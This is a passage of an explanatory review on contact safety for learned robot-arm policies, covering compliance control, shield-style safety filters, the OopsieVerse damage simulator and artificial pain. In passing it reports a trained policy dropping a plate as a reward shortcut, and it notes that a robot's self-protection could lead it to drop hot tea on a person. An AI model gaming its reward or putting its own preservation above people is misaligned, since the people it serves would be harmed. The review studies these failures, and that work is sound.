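| Task | Fixed at 400 N/m | Fixed at 1,200 N/m | Learned stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 15% | 80% | 80% |
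| Fit a band around a pulley | 40% | 35% | 70% |
| Route a cable through three hooks | 60% | 0% | 75% |

The soft policy couldn't align the peg. The stiff policy pulled so hard on the cable that it shifted the base or missed the last hook. Low stiffness wasn't always gentler, because the soft policy's large tracking errors in the cable task led to frequent collisions with the base. In successful trials of the peg and pulley tasks, the stiff policy's peak forces were well above the learned policy's.

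*Imp-ACT* gets its stiffness labels from a controller that adjusts its stiffness while the operator works. The stiffness starts at 200 N/m. Whenever the arm is more than 5 cm from its target, the controller gradually raises the stiffness along the direction of motion, up to 1,000 N/m. It lowers the stiffness once the arm is close to its target and the contact force is falling. Stiffness in the other two directions stays at 200 N/m. The policy learns to predict the stiffness from images, the robot's state and the measured wrench.

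On the wiping task, the learned policy had a mean peak force of 43.2 N, about the same as the fixed soft arm and less than half that of the stiff arm. It took 20.3 seconds, between the two. It also vibrated far less against the board than either. The results for plug insertion, over 25 trials each, were:

| | Fixed at 200 N/m | Fixed at 1,000 N/m | Learned stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 72% | 76% |
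| Mean peak force | 31.3 N | 38.4 N | 23.0 N |
| Mean sideways force | 7.8 N | 11.9 N | 4.4 N |

Compliant control succeeded in just one more trial than the stiff arm. The difference in force is more convincing, particularly for sideways force, which comes mostly from misalignment. But the force averages include only successful trials, so they leave out the jammed plugs that may have produced the highest forces.

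Neither way of labelling stiffness measures danger. If every demonstrator steered around a wine glass along the same narrow path, the variance method would make the robot stiffest beside the glass. The *Imp-ACT* controller stiffens when something holds the arm back, which is appropriate for overcoming friction but not when a person is in the way. The trained policy also became stiffer as contact force rose. The trials involved only a board and a socket, so they don't show how the policy would respond to contact with a person's arm.

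The two systems also lack a guarantee of passivity. Khalil and colleagues smooth changes in stiffness over time, and *Imp-ACT* leaves a passivity filter to future work. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) builds energy limits into both training and deployment. According to *Wrench-ACT* (2026), engineers still have to tune stiffness bounds, damping and mode-switching thresholds by hand, or estimate them with special procedures, for each new task.

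### What a soft robot can still damage

Compliance reduces the force that a given position error produces, but it doesn't limit the error. An arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m presses with 100 N if its target position is 50 cm past the point of contact with a person. The force is limited only if the software also caps the distance between the arm and its target.

Even a bounded force may be too much. In the whiteboard example, the soft arm would press on a hand with 16 N for as long as the target stayed behind the board. This is probably harmless to an adult if the arm is holding a flat eraser, but if it is holding a screwdriver, the pressure under the tool's corner would far exceed the limit for the back of the hand.

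A robot may also be compliant in the arm but not in the gripper. The *Imp-ACT* policy varies the arm's stiffness but can only open or close the gripper, so a finger caught between the jaws gets the gripper's full force however soft the arm is.

Some tasks require stiffness or force. A robot lifting a heavy pan can compensate for the pan's known weight, but at a stiffness of 200 N/m, every unexpected kilogram makes the arm sag by about 5 cm. If the pan holds hot oil, the sag could be more dangerous than a stiff arm. Turning a tight valve or pushing in a stiff plug takes a large force, and a force limit low enough to protect a bystander's hand might prevent the robot from doing the job.

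Despite these limits, a fixed force bound has the important advantage of holding even when the robot misjudges the scene. A camera may miss a hand under a cloth, and a policy may mistake a child's arm for part of a chair. In either case, a robot arm with a fixed stiffness of 200 N/m and a position error capped at 10 cm presses with at most 20 N in steady contact. Engineers can check both numbers without knowing anything about the neural network that chooses the targets.

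Learning the stiffness reduces this advantage, because a policy that misreads the scene may choose the wrong stiffness as well as the wrong target. The force bound then depends on the highest stiffness the policy is allowed to request. At 1,000 N/m with the same cap, the bound is 100 N. *Imp-ACT* keeps part of the protection by fixing the stiffness at 200 N/m in the directions perpendicular to the motion.

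Even the lower bound can be too much for some objects within the robot's reach. A steady, blunt force of 20 N is well below the Magdeburg group's limit for the jaw muscle, but far above the grip force expected to break an egg in the VisForce experiments.

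## Limits enforced outside the learned policy

Capping the gap between the arm and its target sets a limit that holds whatever the policy outputs. A more general design puts a separate layer of software, called a shield or safety filter, between the policy and the motors. The filter receives every command and passes it on, alters it or replaces it with a stop. The policy can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the safety guarantee comes from the filter, which is simple enough for engineers to analyse mathematically.

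### Speed caps, force stops and safe distances

The simplest filter caps the robot's speed. According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 includes a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact as safe at speeds up to 0.25 m/s. They object that sharp tools can still injure people and that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed. In the spring model, a 4 kg arm moving at 0.25 m/s stays just within the sustained limit for a trapped hand, but an 8 kg arm exceeds it by almost 40%.

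A force stop halts the arm when the measured force passes a threshold. It does not slow the arm while it moves freely, but it acts too late to reduce the first peak in force, and the threshold has to be higher than the force the task requires.

Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it. In a factory, a light curtain can trigger the stop when someone crosses it. Newer systems track the person and keep recalculating the safe distance, assuming a body part approaches at up to 1.6 m/s. If detection and braking take half a second, a hand can travel 80 cm in that time. The robot must start braking while the distance to the hand is at least 80 cm plus the distance the arm itself will cover.

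Thumm and colleagues measured how much such rules slow a robot down. Cameras recorded the movements of six people as each did five tasks in a robot's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. The researchers then replayed the recordings beside a simulated robot that moved back and forth between two points on the same table. They compared how much of its path the simulated robot completed with how much it would have completed without restrictions.

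| Rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Track the person and stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |

This was a hard case because the people worked within the robot's reach. A robot that people only occasionally walk past would lose much less time.

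### SARA shield, step by step

Thumm and colleagues developed SARA shield to let a robot keep moving near people, and even touch them, as long as the contact carries too little energy to injure them. The name refers to reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach within a given time. On a real robot arm, the software ran its safety check about 167 times a second.

1. It converts the policy's action into a planned motion. It takes the next small step of that motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a stop along the same path.
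2. It predicts every position the person could occupy before the arm has stopped. Each body part gets a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, which is large enough to allow for measurement error, delay and movement at up to 1.6 m/s. If stopping takes 0.2 seconds, a hand's capsule extends at least 32 cm in every direction.
3. It does the same for each segment of the arm. If no robot capsule overlaps a human one, contact is impossible and the step is safe.
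4. If capsules do overlap, it checks whether the body part could be trapped against a table or wall, or between two segments of the arm. It rules out trapping if the person can't reach the surface in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the robot is moving away from the surface. It treats any contact for which it can't rule out trapping as constrained.
5. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of robot surface.
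6. If the whole step and stop pass, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified stop can follow. It therefore always has a verified stop available, whatever the policy commands.

The check also covers cases where both hands could be caught under the arm together. The software then treats them as one body part, adds their diameters and applies the lower energy limit.

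The limit for a hand is 0.49 joules for blunt contact. For an edge, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped. A moving 4 kg mass would reach these limits at about 0.5, 0.43 and 0.1 m/s.

The limits don't all provide the same protection. A wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with 2 joules, four times the blunt limit, because the wedge limit is based on injuries to pig feet and the blunt limit on pain. The blunt limit is also high for a trapped hand. In the spring model, an impact at that limit, 0.49 joules, produces a peak force of about 270 N, which is within the short-impact limit but almost twice the sustained limit that Zanella and colleagues recommend wherever clamping is possible. SARA shield relies on a separate reaction to handle the squeezing that follows the impact, and this reaction took up to 100 milliseconds in the tests.

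### How well SARA shield worked

In the replayed recordings, when the software classified contacts as free or constrained, the robot completed 92.6% of its path with a blunt end effector and 92.5% with sharp ones. When the software treated every contact as constrained, the robot completed 82.3% with both types. The published limits for blunt contact are the same for free and trapped body parts, so it is unclear why classifying contacts helped with the blunt end effector.

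Thumm and colleagues also ran the shield on a real arm while a person worked beside it. The robot completed 93.7% of its path, compared with 55.9% when it had to stop before any possible contact.

To test contact with trapped body parts, the researchers then had the arm strike a certified force-measuring device five times for each combination of four surface shapes and five body regions. No measurement exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the body part's position by hand, so this tested the control of energy but not the tracking of people.

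To represent body parts that are free to move, the researchers had the arm strike a pendulum carrying different weights, and they calculated the pendulum's energy from how high it swung. That energy was always below the limit. This is weaker evidence that the robot's own energy was below the limit, because the pendulum receives all of the robot's energy only if their masses match and the collision is perfectly elastic.

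### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that the robot knows where the person is, to within a fixed error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, and Thumm and colleagues suggest that laser scanners or depth cameras could replace it. But the error must always stay within the limit, not just on average. If the software allows for an error of 5 cm, the guarantee doesn't cover a hand that the tracker misplaces by 20 cm, or a child behind a sofa whom the tracker fails to detect.

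The software also needs a map of everything a person could be trapped against. If someone rolls a trolley that isn't on the map into the workspace, the software may classify a hand trapped against it as free. With an edged tool, it would then permit almost 19 times as much energy as it should.

The guarantee assumes that people don't cause a harmful contact by moving into the robot. The software uses the hand's top speed to predict where the hand could be, but leaves that speed out when it calculates the collision energy. A hand swung at 1.6 m/s into a stationary 4 kg robot arm would exceed the 1.4 m/s limit in the spring model, and stopping the robot wouldn't prevent this.

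### The safe motion unit

A safe motion unit uses injury data to limit the robot's speed. Its software calculates the arm's reflected mass in the direction of the person. It then looks up the highest speed at which an object of that mass causes no more than an accepted level of injury, and slows the robot to that speed if necessary. A posture with a lower reflected mass allows a higher speed.

*Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* demonstrates the method with a screwdriver. The researchers found a posture in which the effective mass at the tip was 1.5 kg. They looked up the speed limit for that mass, with skin imprints as the worst acceptable outcome, and drove the screwdriver into pig tissue at that speed. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) adds a second speed limit, based on the distance to the person, to avoid hazards from involuntary movements. Near a person, the robot moves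 at the lowest of the task speed and the two limits.

Better information about the likely contact can raise the permitted speed. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that knowing beforehand whether the robot would hit a finger or the hand could allow up to eight times the speed, if skin imprints are acceptable.

The original safe motion unit assumes a stationary person and a known direction of contact, but Thumm and colleagues point out that the direction isn't known in practice. SARA shield avoids the problem by counting the arm's energy in every direction. In their replayed recordings, a safe motion unit adapted to the same energy limits completed 83.4% of the path with a blunt end effector and 80.4% with sharp ones.

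### Energy tanks

An energy tank can also limit how much energy the controller puts into the arm. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes a tank that starts with a fixed amount of energy. In each control cycle, software calculates how much energy the requested force would add to the arm's motion and subtracts it from the tank. If this would take the tank below its minimum, the software scales the force down without changing its direction.

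In free motion, the arm draws energy from the tank to speed up and returns it when braking, so the sum of its kinetic energy and the energy in the tank stays constant. An arm that starts at rest with a usable budget of 0.5 joules can therefore never have more than 0.5 joules of kinetic energy. If its effective mass is 4 kg, it can't exceed 0.5 m/s.

The method doesn't require an accurate model of the arm's inertia, and the energy budget can change depending on which body part is nearest. But a person who pushes the arm adds energy that didn't come from the tank, so the controller has to remove any excess through damping. Benzi and colleagues tested the system only in simulation.

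The tank's energy budget is hard to choose. Zanella and colleagues explain that if it is too small, the controller may run out of energy before finishing the task, and if it is too large, the tank never restricts the controller. They also note that setting the budget to the energy that human tissue can safely absorb, as Benzi and colleagues do, treats every body part as trapped and slows the robot more than necessary. Even a suitable budget doesn't limit how quickly the arm releases its energy, so some controllers limit power as well.

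*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) puts an energy tank between a VLA and a compliant controller. The VLA identifies the object and the stage of the task, and outputs a virtual mass, damping and stiffness. A shield clips these values to fixed ranges and draws energy from the tank for any increase in mass or stiffness. The earlier jump from 200 to 1,000 N/m at a stretch of 5 cm would take 1 joule. If the tank has only 0.4 joules available, the stiffness rises to 520 N/m.

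Cao and colleagues gave the shield 1,000 deliberately bad proposals. None violated the passivity condition, compared with 50.5% when they removed the step that enforces it. In 192 simulated connector insertions, the robot succeeded only 31.8% of the time, which was still the best result among the controllers compared. About nine trials exceeded the safety limits, and since none of them violated passivity, the cause must have been excess force or torque.

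### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set with a single number, h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its boundary. The filter accepts a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If a command breaks the rule, the filter chooses the nearest one that satisfies it.

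Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 5 cm from a wine glass. The filter limits the arm's approach speed to αh, where h is the distance to the glass minus 5 cm and α is 2 per second. At 25 cm, h is 0.2 metres, so the limit is 0.4 m/s. The limit falls to 0.1 m/s at 10 cm and zero at 5 cm. If the policy commands an approach at 0.3 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 25 cm but cuts the speed to 0.1 m/s at 10 cm. It doesn't need to change any sideways movement.

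The same inequality can limit energy if h is the permitted energy minus the arm's kinetic energy. But the recent VLA filters described in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mainly avoid collisions. *WBAG* (2026) covers the whole arm and any object the robot has grasped. A filter that covered only the gripper could keep it clear of a shelf while the elbow or a held bottle hit the shelf. WBAG builds its model of the scene from camera images and doesn't require retraining the VLA.

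Even small changes to a command can disrupt a learned policy. A barrier filter may push the arm off its path, where the cameras record views absent from the demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter, PACS, that only brakes. It turns the policy's whole action chunk into a smooth path and slows or stops the arm along that path, using the same kind of check as SARA shield. The policy receives images and joint angles but no velocities, so slowing down doesn't make its input look unusual.

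Römer and colleagues compared the filters on three simulated tasks while a ball moved across the table. The policy's average success rate was 4% with a barrier function. With PACS, it was 69% when the robot had to avoid all contact and 72% when it could make low-energy contact. Without a filter, the policy succeeded 91% of the time under a conventional controller but 70% under what appears to be the PACS setup with its filter switched off. If so, most of the remaining loss came from converting the actions into a path rather than from braking. The comparison used only one barrier function, chosen by PACS's developers, so a better design might narrow the gap.

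Braking has its own weakness. A stopped robot can't move out of someone's way, while a barrier filter can steer it around them.

### Limits while the robot is still learning

A robot that learns by trial and error may do damage before it has learned anything. Zhang and colleagues distinguish safe exploration, which limits harm during training, from safe execution afterward. Training in simulation, as in FORGE, avoids breaking real parts. For training on a real robot, one method uses separate policies for the task and for recovery, and the recovery policy can take over when the robot nears an unsafe state. Other methods learn to predict which actions are risky, but these predictors also need training.

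A limit enforced outside the policy works from the robot's first attempt. Zanella and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent that learned to complete its task within an energy tank's budget, and the same budget can apply after training. Training with the filter on should also reduce the mismatch that Römer and colleagues found, because the policy can adapt to the filter's interventions.

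For contact-rich tasks, the filter can't forbid contact. Zhang and colleagues recommend limits on the size of the force, how fast it rises, and the total impulse (force added up over time), with stricter limits for fragile surfaces. But a limit set too low makes some tasks impossible to learn. A robot restricted to 10 N could never close the FORGE buckle that needed 15 N. The policy also never observes what happens above the limit, so it can't learn what the limit prevents.

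### Hazards nobody wrote down

Because an outside limit applies to any policy, engineers can replace the VLA without having to prove the limit again.

But a filter protects only against the hazards its designers specified. SARA shield, for example, would not stop a slow-moving arm from pouring boiling water over someone's hand.

People are easier to protect than unfamiliar objects because human bodies are similar enough for a table of limits by body region to be useful. No such table exists for everything in a kitchen. The limit for blunt contact with a hand is 0.49 joules, the energy of a 50-gram egg that has fallen one metre, so a robot could stay within its limits for people and still break eggs.

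A barrier function can prevent accidental bumps against an unfamiliar object, since it needs only the object's shape and position. It is less useful when the robot has to grasp the object, because the safe force depends on what the object is made of. A single low force limit for everything would rule out tasks such as wiping, so each object needs its own limit. Setting that limit requires some understanding of the scene, and the safety guarantee would depend on that understanding being correct.

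### When the contact is the task

Fixed force limits are hard to apply to lifting a patient. A person who weighs 70 kg presses down with about 690 N, or 345 N on each of two robot arms. The force on each arm exceeds the sustained limit for any body region in the earlier table, though a lift would spread it over a large area. Those limits are based mainly on tests of slow, sustained pressure at single points on the body, not on tests of carrying a person. According to Zanella and colleagues, current standards barely address tasks with continuous physical contact, and collision measures don't capture the strain that prolonged or repeated loading can cause.

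Stopping may not be safe either, because a robot that halts halfway through a lift leaves the patient hanging in the air. The robot has to decide whether to finish the lift, lower the patient or wait for help, and the right choice may depend on whether the patient is slipping or in pain. It also has to place its arms so that they support the body without pressing on an injured hip. Much of the judgement needed for these decisions would have to come from the learned policy.

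Outside limits can also be useful when the robot is meant to touch a person. In Römer and colleagues' feeding task, the robot puts a fork into a person's mouth. The learned policy guides the fork while a separate filter limits the arm's energy. That limit prevents a hard blow but not a slow push that goes too deep, so the robot also needs a limit on force or depth.

For a robot that lifts patients, engineers could cap the total force, speed and tilt, and make it lower the patient slowly when something goes wrong. These limits would prevent a fast drop or a violent jerk. But they would have to allow hundreds of newtons on the patient's body, enough to injure someone if the arm presses on the wrong place, and the learned policy would still determine where it presses.

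## Training on damage and artificial pain

A safety filter can block a harmful command, but it doesn't make the policy less likely to issue one. Some researchers therefore compute the damage each action does and train the policy on the result. Others build rewards and reflexes that they call pain, modeled on the way pain helps animals avoid injury.

### How OopsieVerse computes damage

OopsieVerse, the household simulator by Balaji and colleagues, gives the robot and every tracked object a health value that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. If an object has several rigid parts, such as a cabinet and its drawer, each part has its own health value, and the object's health equals that of the part with the lowest health.

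At every simulation step, software calculates the mechanical, thermal and fluid damage to each part and subtracts the total from that part's health.

1. The simulator supplies the part's acceleration and the force at each of its contact points.
2. The software splits each force into a component along the acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of the components along the acceleration to get F∥, which mostly reflects blows. It does the same with the remaining components to get F⊥, which mostly reflects squeezing and pressing.
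3. It combines the two sums into a single load:

load = α × F∥ + β × F⊥

4. It converts any load above a threshold E into lost health:

damage per step = Λ × max(0, load − E)

The weights α and β set how sensitive the part is to blows and to sustained pressure. Λ is the number of health points lost for each unit of load above the threshold. The software adds the sizes of the forces, so the forces from a gripper's two jaws don't cancel out as they do in a wrist sensor. If the jaws squeeze a glass with 10 N from each side, the software counts a total of 20 N.

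The first four rows below are the settings Balaji and colleagues chose for a wine glass and a box of crackers. The other rows apply the formula to three made-up contacts, taking the forces in newtons.

| | Wine glass | Box of crackers |
|---|---|---|
| α (blows) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| β (sustained pressure) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| E (threshold) | 15 | 200 |
| Λ (health lost per unit of excess load) | 100 | 1 |
| Damage per step from a 20 N blow | 500 | 0 |
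| Damage per step from 20 N of squeezing | 0 | 0 |
| Damage per step from 260 N of squeezing | 11,500 | 8 |

The 20 N blow puts a load of 20 on the glass, 5 above its threshold, and destroys it in one step. A load of 15 does no damage to the glass, but even a load of 16 destroys it in one step. The same 20 N blow puts a load of only 2 on the crackers. The box begins to lose health when the squeezing exceeds 250 N, and at 260 N it lasts 13 steps.

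The formula has no term for contact area, so the corner of a screwdriver does no more damage than a flat palm pressing equally hard. It also has no term for the length of a simulation step, so halving the step without changing Λ doubles the damage per second from a sustained squeeze.

Thermal damage follows the same pattern, with an upper and a lower temperature limit. A laptop at 60 degrees is 10 degrees over its limit and loses one health point per step. For fluid damage, the software counts the simulated liquid particles that touch a part. A laptop loses five points per step for each particle beyond 20. Only one of the two simulators that OopsieVerse supports can model heat and liquids.

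### When success includes damage

OopsieVerse includes 32 tasks, most of which have a shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage. Balaji and colleagues used eight of them to test GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, without training it further. A trial counted as safe only if the robot reached the goal and the software recorded no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
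| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Put food in a microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

The researchers report 30 trials per task, but the percentages are all multiples of four, which fits 25 trials better. With either count, GR00T opened the microwave door safely about once. Average health in that task was only 34 out of 100, so the damage wasn't trivial.

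Failed attempts can also do damage. GR00T never caused damage when it successfully put food in the microwave, but average health in that task was 29, so the failed attempts must have done the damage. π0 did worse on the four kitchen tasks for which the researchers report its results. It completed 17.5% of trials, none of them safely.

These figures depend on the thresholds. When a robot opens a door, the benchmark checks for strain on the door or the robot, and a higher limit for either would raise the safe completion rate. The gap between the two columns is still informative, because a conventional benchmark would report only the first.

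### Removing harmful demonstrations

A damage signal can improve imitation learning by showing people when they are being careless, or by identifying which recordings to discard. Balaji and colleagues tried both on five tasks: shelving a cereal box beside bottles and a wine glass, lifting an egg, adding wood to a fire, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping a counter. Operators recorded half of the demonstrations with live health bars on the screen and half without. The researchers then trained separate policies on five sets of data:

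- all the demonstrations
- only those recorded with health bars
- only those recorded without them
- all demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all demonstrations, minus the individual moments that led to damage within the next eight steps

They ran each policy 30 times per task and counted a trial as safe if the robot reached the goal with every object's health above 95. The wiping policy trained on all the data finished every time, but only 35% of its trials were safe. The expected damage in this task is to the robot, from pressing too hard on the counter. Across the five tasks, safe completion improved substantially with health bars and with either kind of filtering.

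Filtering changes the data but not the imitation loss, so the policy copies more careful people without necessarily learning why they were careful. On the shelving task, the policy trained without health bars often pushed the box toward fragile objects, while the filtered policy usually aimed for the right side of the shelf, next to a bag. The filtered policy may have learned that glasses break, or only to aim for the right side. The researchers varied the objects' positions and sizes at random but report no test with the glass and the bag swapped.

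They also ran two policies per task on a real Franka Panda arm. The tasks were shelving the cereal box and pouring water, with 10 trials per method on each task. Unsafe behaviour meant knocking over fragile objects or spilling water on the laptop.

| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without health bars | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Harmful demonstrations removed | 75% | 65% | 15% |

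Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 trials in 20 to 3 in 20, which is too large a difference to be chance. But the filtering may not account for the whole drop, because the filtered data included demonstrations recorded with health bars and the comparison data didn't.

These policies received the robot's joint readings and the objects' positions but no camera images, so they couldn't have recognised an unfamiliar object as fragile. The experiment therefore shows that carefulness learned in simulation can carry over to a real arm for known objects. Twenty trials per method are also too few to reliably estimate how often rare accidents happen.

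### Damage as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the damage can enter the reward directly:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

The weight w sets the penalty for each lost health point. Unlike FORGE's force penalty, this penalty can differ between two objects that receive the same force.

Balaji and colleagues tested it in three ways. In the first, they left the shelving policy, a flow-matching policy trained without health bars, unchanged and trained a second network to choose its starting noise so that its actions did less damage. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%. The gain may have been modest because the method can only select among motions the original policy can produce.

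In a task that involved moving a glass of water, a policy trained on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations always reached the goal but did so safely only 20% of the time. Further training with the damage penalty raised that figure to 100%.

A third policy was trained from scratch to place a plate on a counter. With the task reward alone, it learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to move the plate closer to its goal. Almost none of its trials were safe, compared with over 80% when the reward included damage.

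The water policy's only inputs were the positions and orientations of the gripper and the mug. They didn't include the electronics that a spill could damage, so the policy must have learned a way to move that was safe in that particular scene. The damage signal trained the policy to avoid spills, but not to recognise what a spill would ruin. Moving the electronics might have been enough to make the same motion unsafe.

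Adding damage to the reward also lets the policy trade damage for success. In the water task, success added 300 points and each lost health point subtracted one, so an action that did 50 points of damage and succeeded would still add a net 250 points. The policy has an incentive to avoid that damage if a harmless route earns as much, but not if the only route to the goal does some harm.

Balaji and colleagues describe an alternative in which the policy maximises the task reward while keeping expected damage within a budget. Because the budget limits only the average, a budget of five health points per trial would allow either a small scratch every time or a destroyed object in one trial out of 20. A household might accept either for its plates, but nobody would accept equivalent injuries to people's fingers.

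### Who sets the numbers, and for what

People set the damage parameters by hand for each object. In the published mechanical settings, a beer bottle is as fragile as a wine glass, with a threshold of 15, while a wine bottle has a threshold of 50. Balaji and colleagues argue that the model only needs to separate safe from unsafe behaviour, not predict fractures exactly, and the results on the real arm give some support for this. Balaji and colleagues also suggest that language models could fill in the values from common-sense knowledge.

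The settings cover the robot and 17 kinds of object, from a laptop to a swivel chair, but no people. A designer could add a hand to the simulation and take its threshold from the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, but the formula would still leave out contact area, so 50 N from a screw head would count as harmless. Health points are also hard to interpret for a living body. A plate at 96 out of 100 counts as safe in the imitation experiments, but it isn't clear what injury a hand at 96 would have.

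### Pain as a penalty

The idea of training a robot on a pain-like signal is older than OopsieVerse. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a five-fingered robot hand with a penalty for sudden increases in force, which they described as an intrinsic "pain" signal. The hand acted 20 times a second. If the force on a fingertip rose by m newtons from one step to the next, the penalty was

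penalty = m × (1 − a), where a = 1 / (1 + e^(2 × (m − 2)))

The number a measures how acceptable the impact is. It is close to 1 for a light touch, 0.5 for a rise in force of 2 N and almost zero for a hard blow. The penalty is therefore 0.12 points for a rise of 1 N and nearly 5 points for a rise of 5 N.

The task was to press a block with more than 5 N, for a reward of 1 point. If a single finger goes from zero to 5 N in one step, the penalty is far larger than the reward, but building up the force over five steps reduces the penalty to about 0.6 points, for a net gain of about 0.4. A hand that presses gently should therefore score higher than one that touches nothing.

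When Huang and colleagues trained the simulated hand on the task reward and the penalty alone, it learned to avoid all contact. Its early, clumsy touches brought penalties before it had ever earned the reward, so it stopped touching things and had no chance to learn that pressing gently would earn the reward.

They fixed this by adding a curiosity bonus based on the penalty. Five small neural networks learned to predict the size of each action's penalty, and the hand received a bonus when the actual penalty differed from their predictions. The bonus shrank as the penalty grew, so the hand was rewarded for experimenting with light touches but not for hitting the block. A more common form of curiosity, which rewards unexpected changes in the hand's movement and touch readings, worked less well. With it, the hand tried out interesting finger positions but made little contact.

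With curiosity about the penalty, the hand learned to press the block as quickly as it did without the penalty, and with much smaller impacts. The researchers then made the block "fragile" by ending the trial with a negative reward whenever an impact exceeded 3 N. A hand trained only on the task reward couldn't learn this version because it broke the block a few times and then avoided it. The hand trained with the penalty and curiosity about it succeeded. Tests on a real robot hand with a foam block gave similar results, though the fragility was a software rule and nothing physically broke.

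The OopsieVerse policies probably avoided this problem because two of them could already do their tasks when training started, and the third started with the plate in its gripper and earned more reward as the plate approached the counter. Demonstrations or a reward for partial progress can therefore serve the same purpose as curiosity.

This definition of pain leaves out some of the most dangerous contacts because it penalises only increases in force. A steady grip of 20 N adds no penalty once the hand has reached it, so a robot could slowly clamp a person's finger and hold it there almost unpenalised. Huang and colleagues mention that the method could penalise total force instead. They also write that acceptability should ideally reflect the probability of damage, learned from actual breakages, but they didn't have enough data. OopsieVerse provides a simulated substitute for that data.

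### Pain as a reflex

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, programmed reflexes that act during the contact, whereas a penalty influences behaviour only through training. They modelled a skin 2 cm thick, with three layers of artificial nerve cells that fire when something presses into it. The signals represent the depth and speed of the indentation, the pressure, and whether the contact is repeated. The pressure signal determines which of four pain classes applies.

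| Pain class | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Continue the task and compensate for the disturbance |
| Light | Retract smoothly, then return when the contact ends |
| Moderate | Retract faster and farther, and take longer to return |
| Severe | Abandon the task, support only the arm's own weight and resist fast movement until a person intervenes |

The skin existed only in simulation. For a physical test, Kuehn and Haddadin mounted a tactile fingertip sensor on a Kuka arm and pressed it with a human finger, which triggered the different reflexes. They also added a heat reflex. When the sensor touched a cup of freshly boiled water, every joint moved by five degrees and the arm waited four seconds before returning.

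Kuehn and Haddadin separate the emotional experience of pain from the nerve signals that can lead to it, and they model only the signals. They mainly aim to protect the robot, a problem they consider neglected compared with protecting people. IEEE Spectrum's report on their work, *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, calls human safety the top priority but argues that robots should also avoid hurting themselves.

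When the robot retracts from a contact it classifies as painful, it also relieves the pressure on anyone it has hit, so these reflexes could make collisions less harmful. But a contact it classifies as painless may still hurt someone. During these contacts, the controller adds a torque that grows for as long as something holds the arm out of position, so a person leaning lightly against the robot would meet increasing resistance. Repeated contact also makes the arm stiffer, which helps protect the robot from an object that keeps bumping into it but could also stiffen the arm against a trapped person who pushes on it repeatedly.

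Covering a whole robot with sensors like these takes a lot of wiring, and the result is fragile. NTU Singapore (2020) described a system that needs less wiring and fewer separate components because its artificial pain receptors are memtransistors, electronic devices that combine memory with information processing. Such hardware could make pain receptors cheaper, but someone still has to decide which contacts should trigger a pain signal.

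### A body to look after

In all of these systems, people decide what counts as damage and how much it matters. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask under what conditions a machine might care about what it does. Their answer draws on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep temperature, chemical balance and other body states within survivable limits. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the argument in more detail:

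1. An organism has to keep its body within those limits to survive. Feelings tell it how well it is doing and motivate it to correct problems.
2. An ordinary robot has nothing comparable at stake. People keep it powered and repaired, and its metal body is unaffected by most small injuries.
3. A robot made of soft material with embedded sensors would be easier to injure, and it could detect a cut that threatened its inner parts.
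4. Such a robot could judge its actions by their effect on its own condition. It might invent ways to protect itself that no engineer had programmed.

Man and Damasio expect such a robot to discover basic goals and values instead of receiving them from a designer. They also suggest that it would have an equivalent of feelings. That claim is much harder to test, but contact safety doesn't depend on it, because a robot would benefit from a reason to avoid damage whether or not it felt anything.

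The proposal would have one advantage over a fixed penalty, which covers only the kinds of damage its designer thought of. A robot that monitored its own condition could learn to avoid an unexpected hazard, such as a cleaning fluid that weakened its skin.

### From self-protection to protecting others

A robot that has a reason to avoid damage to itself may still have no reason to avoid damaging others. In the OopsieVerse settings, for example, the robot starts to lose health when sustained pressure on one of its parts exceeds 70 N. If it presses on a wine glass with 60 N, it destroys the glass in one step but isn't harmed itself. The same force exceeds the Magdeburg group's limit for sustained pressure on a person's jaw muscle. The robot could tolerate a blow of about 7,000 N, because its settings make it a hundred times less sensitive to impacts than to sustained pressure.

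A robot's self-protection can also conflict with protecting people. A robot handing someone a cup of tea might drop it to save its gripper from the heat, and the tea could land in that person's lap.

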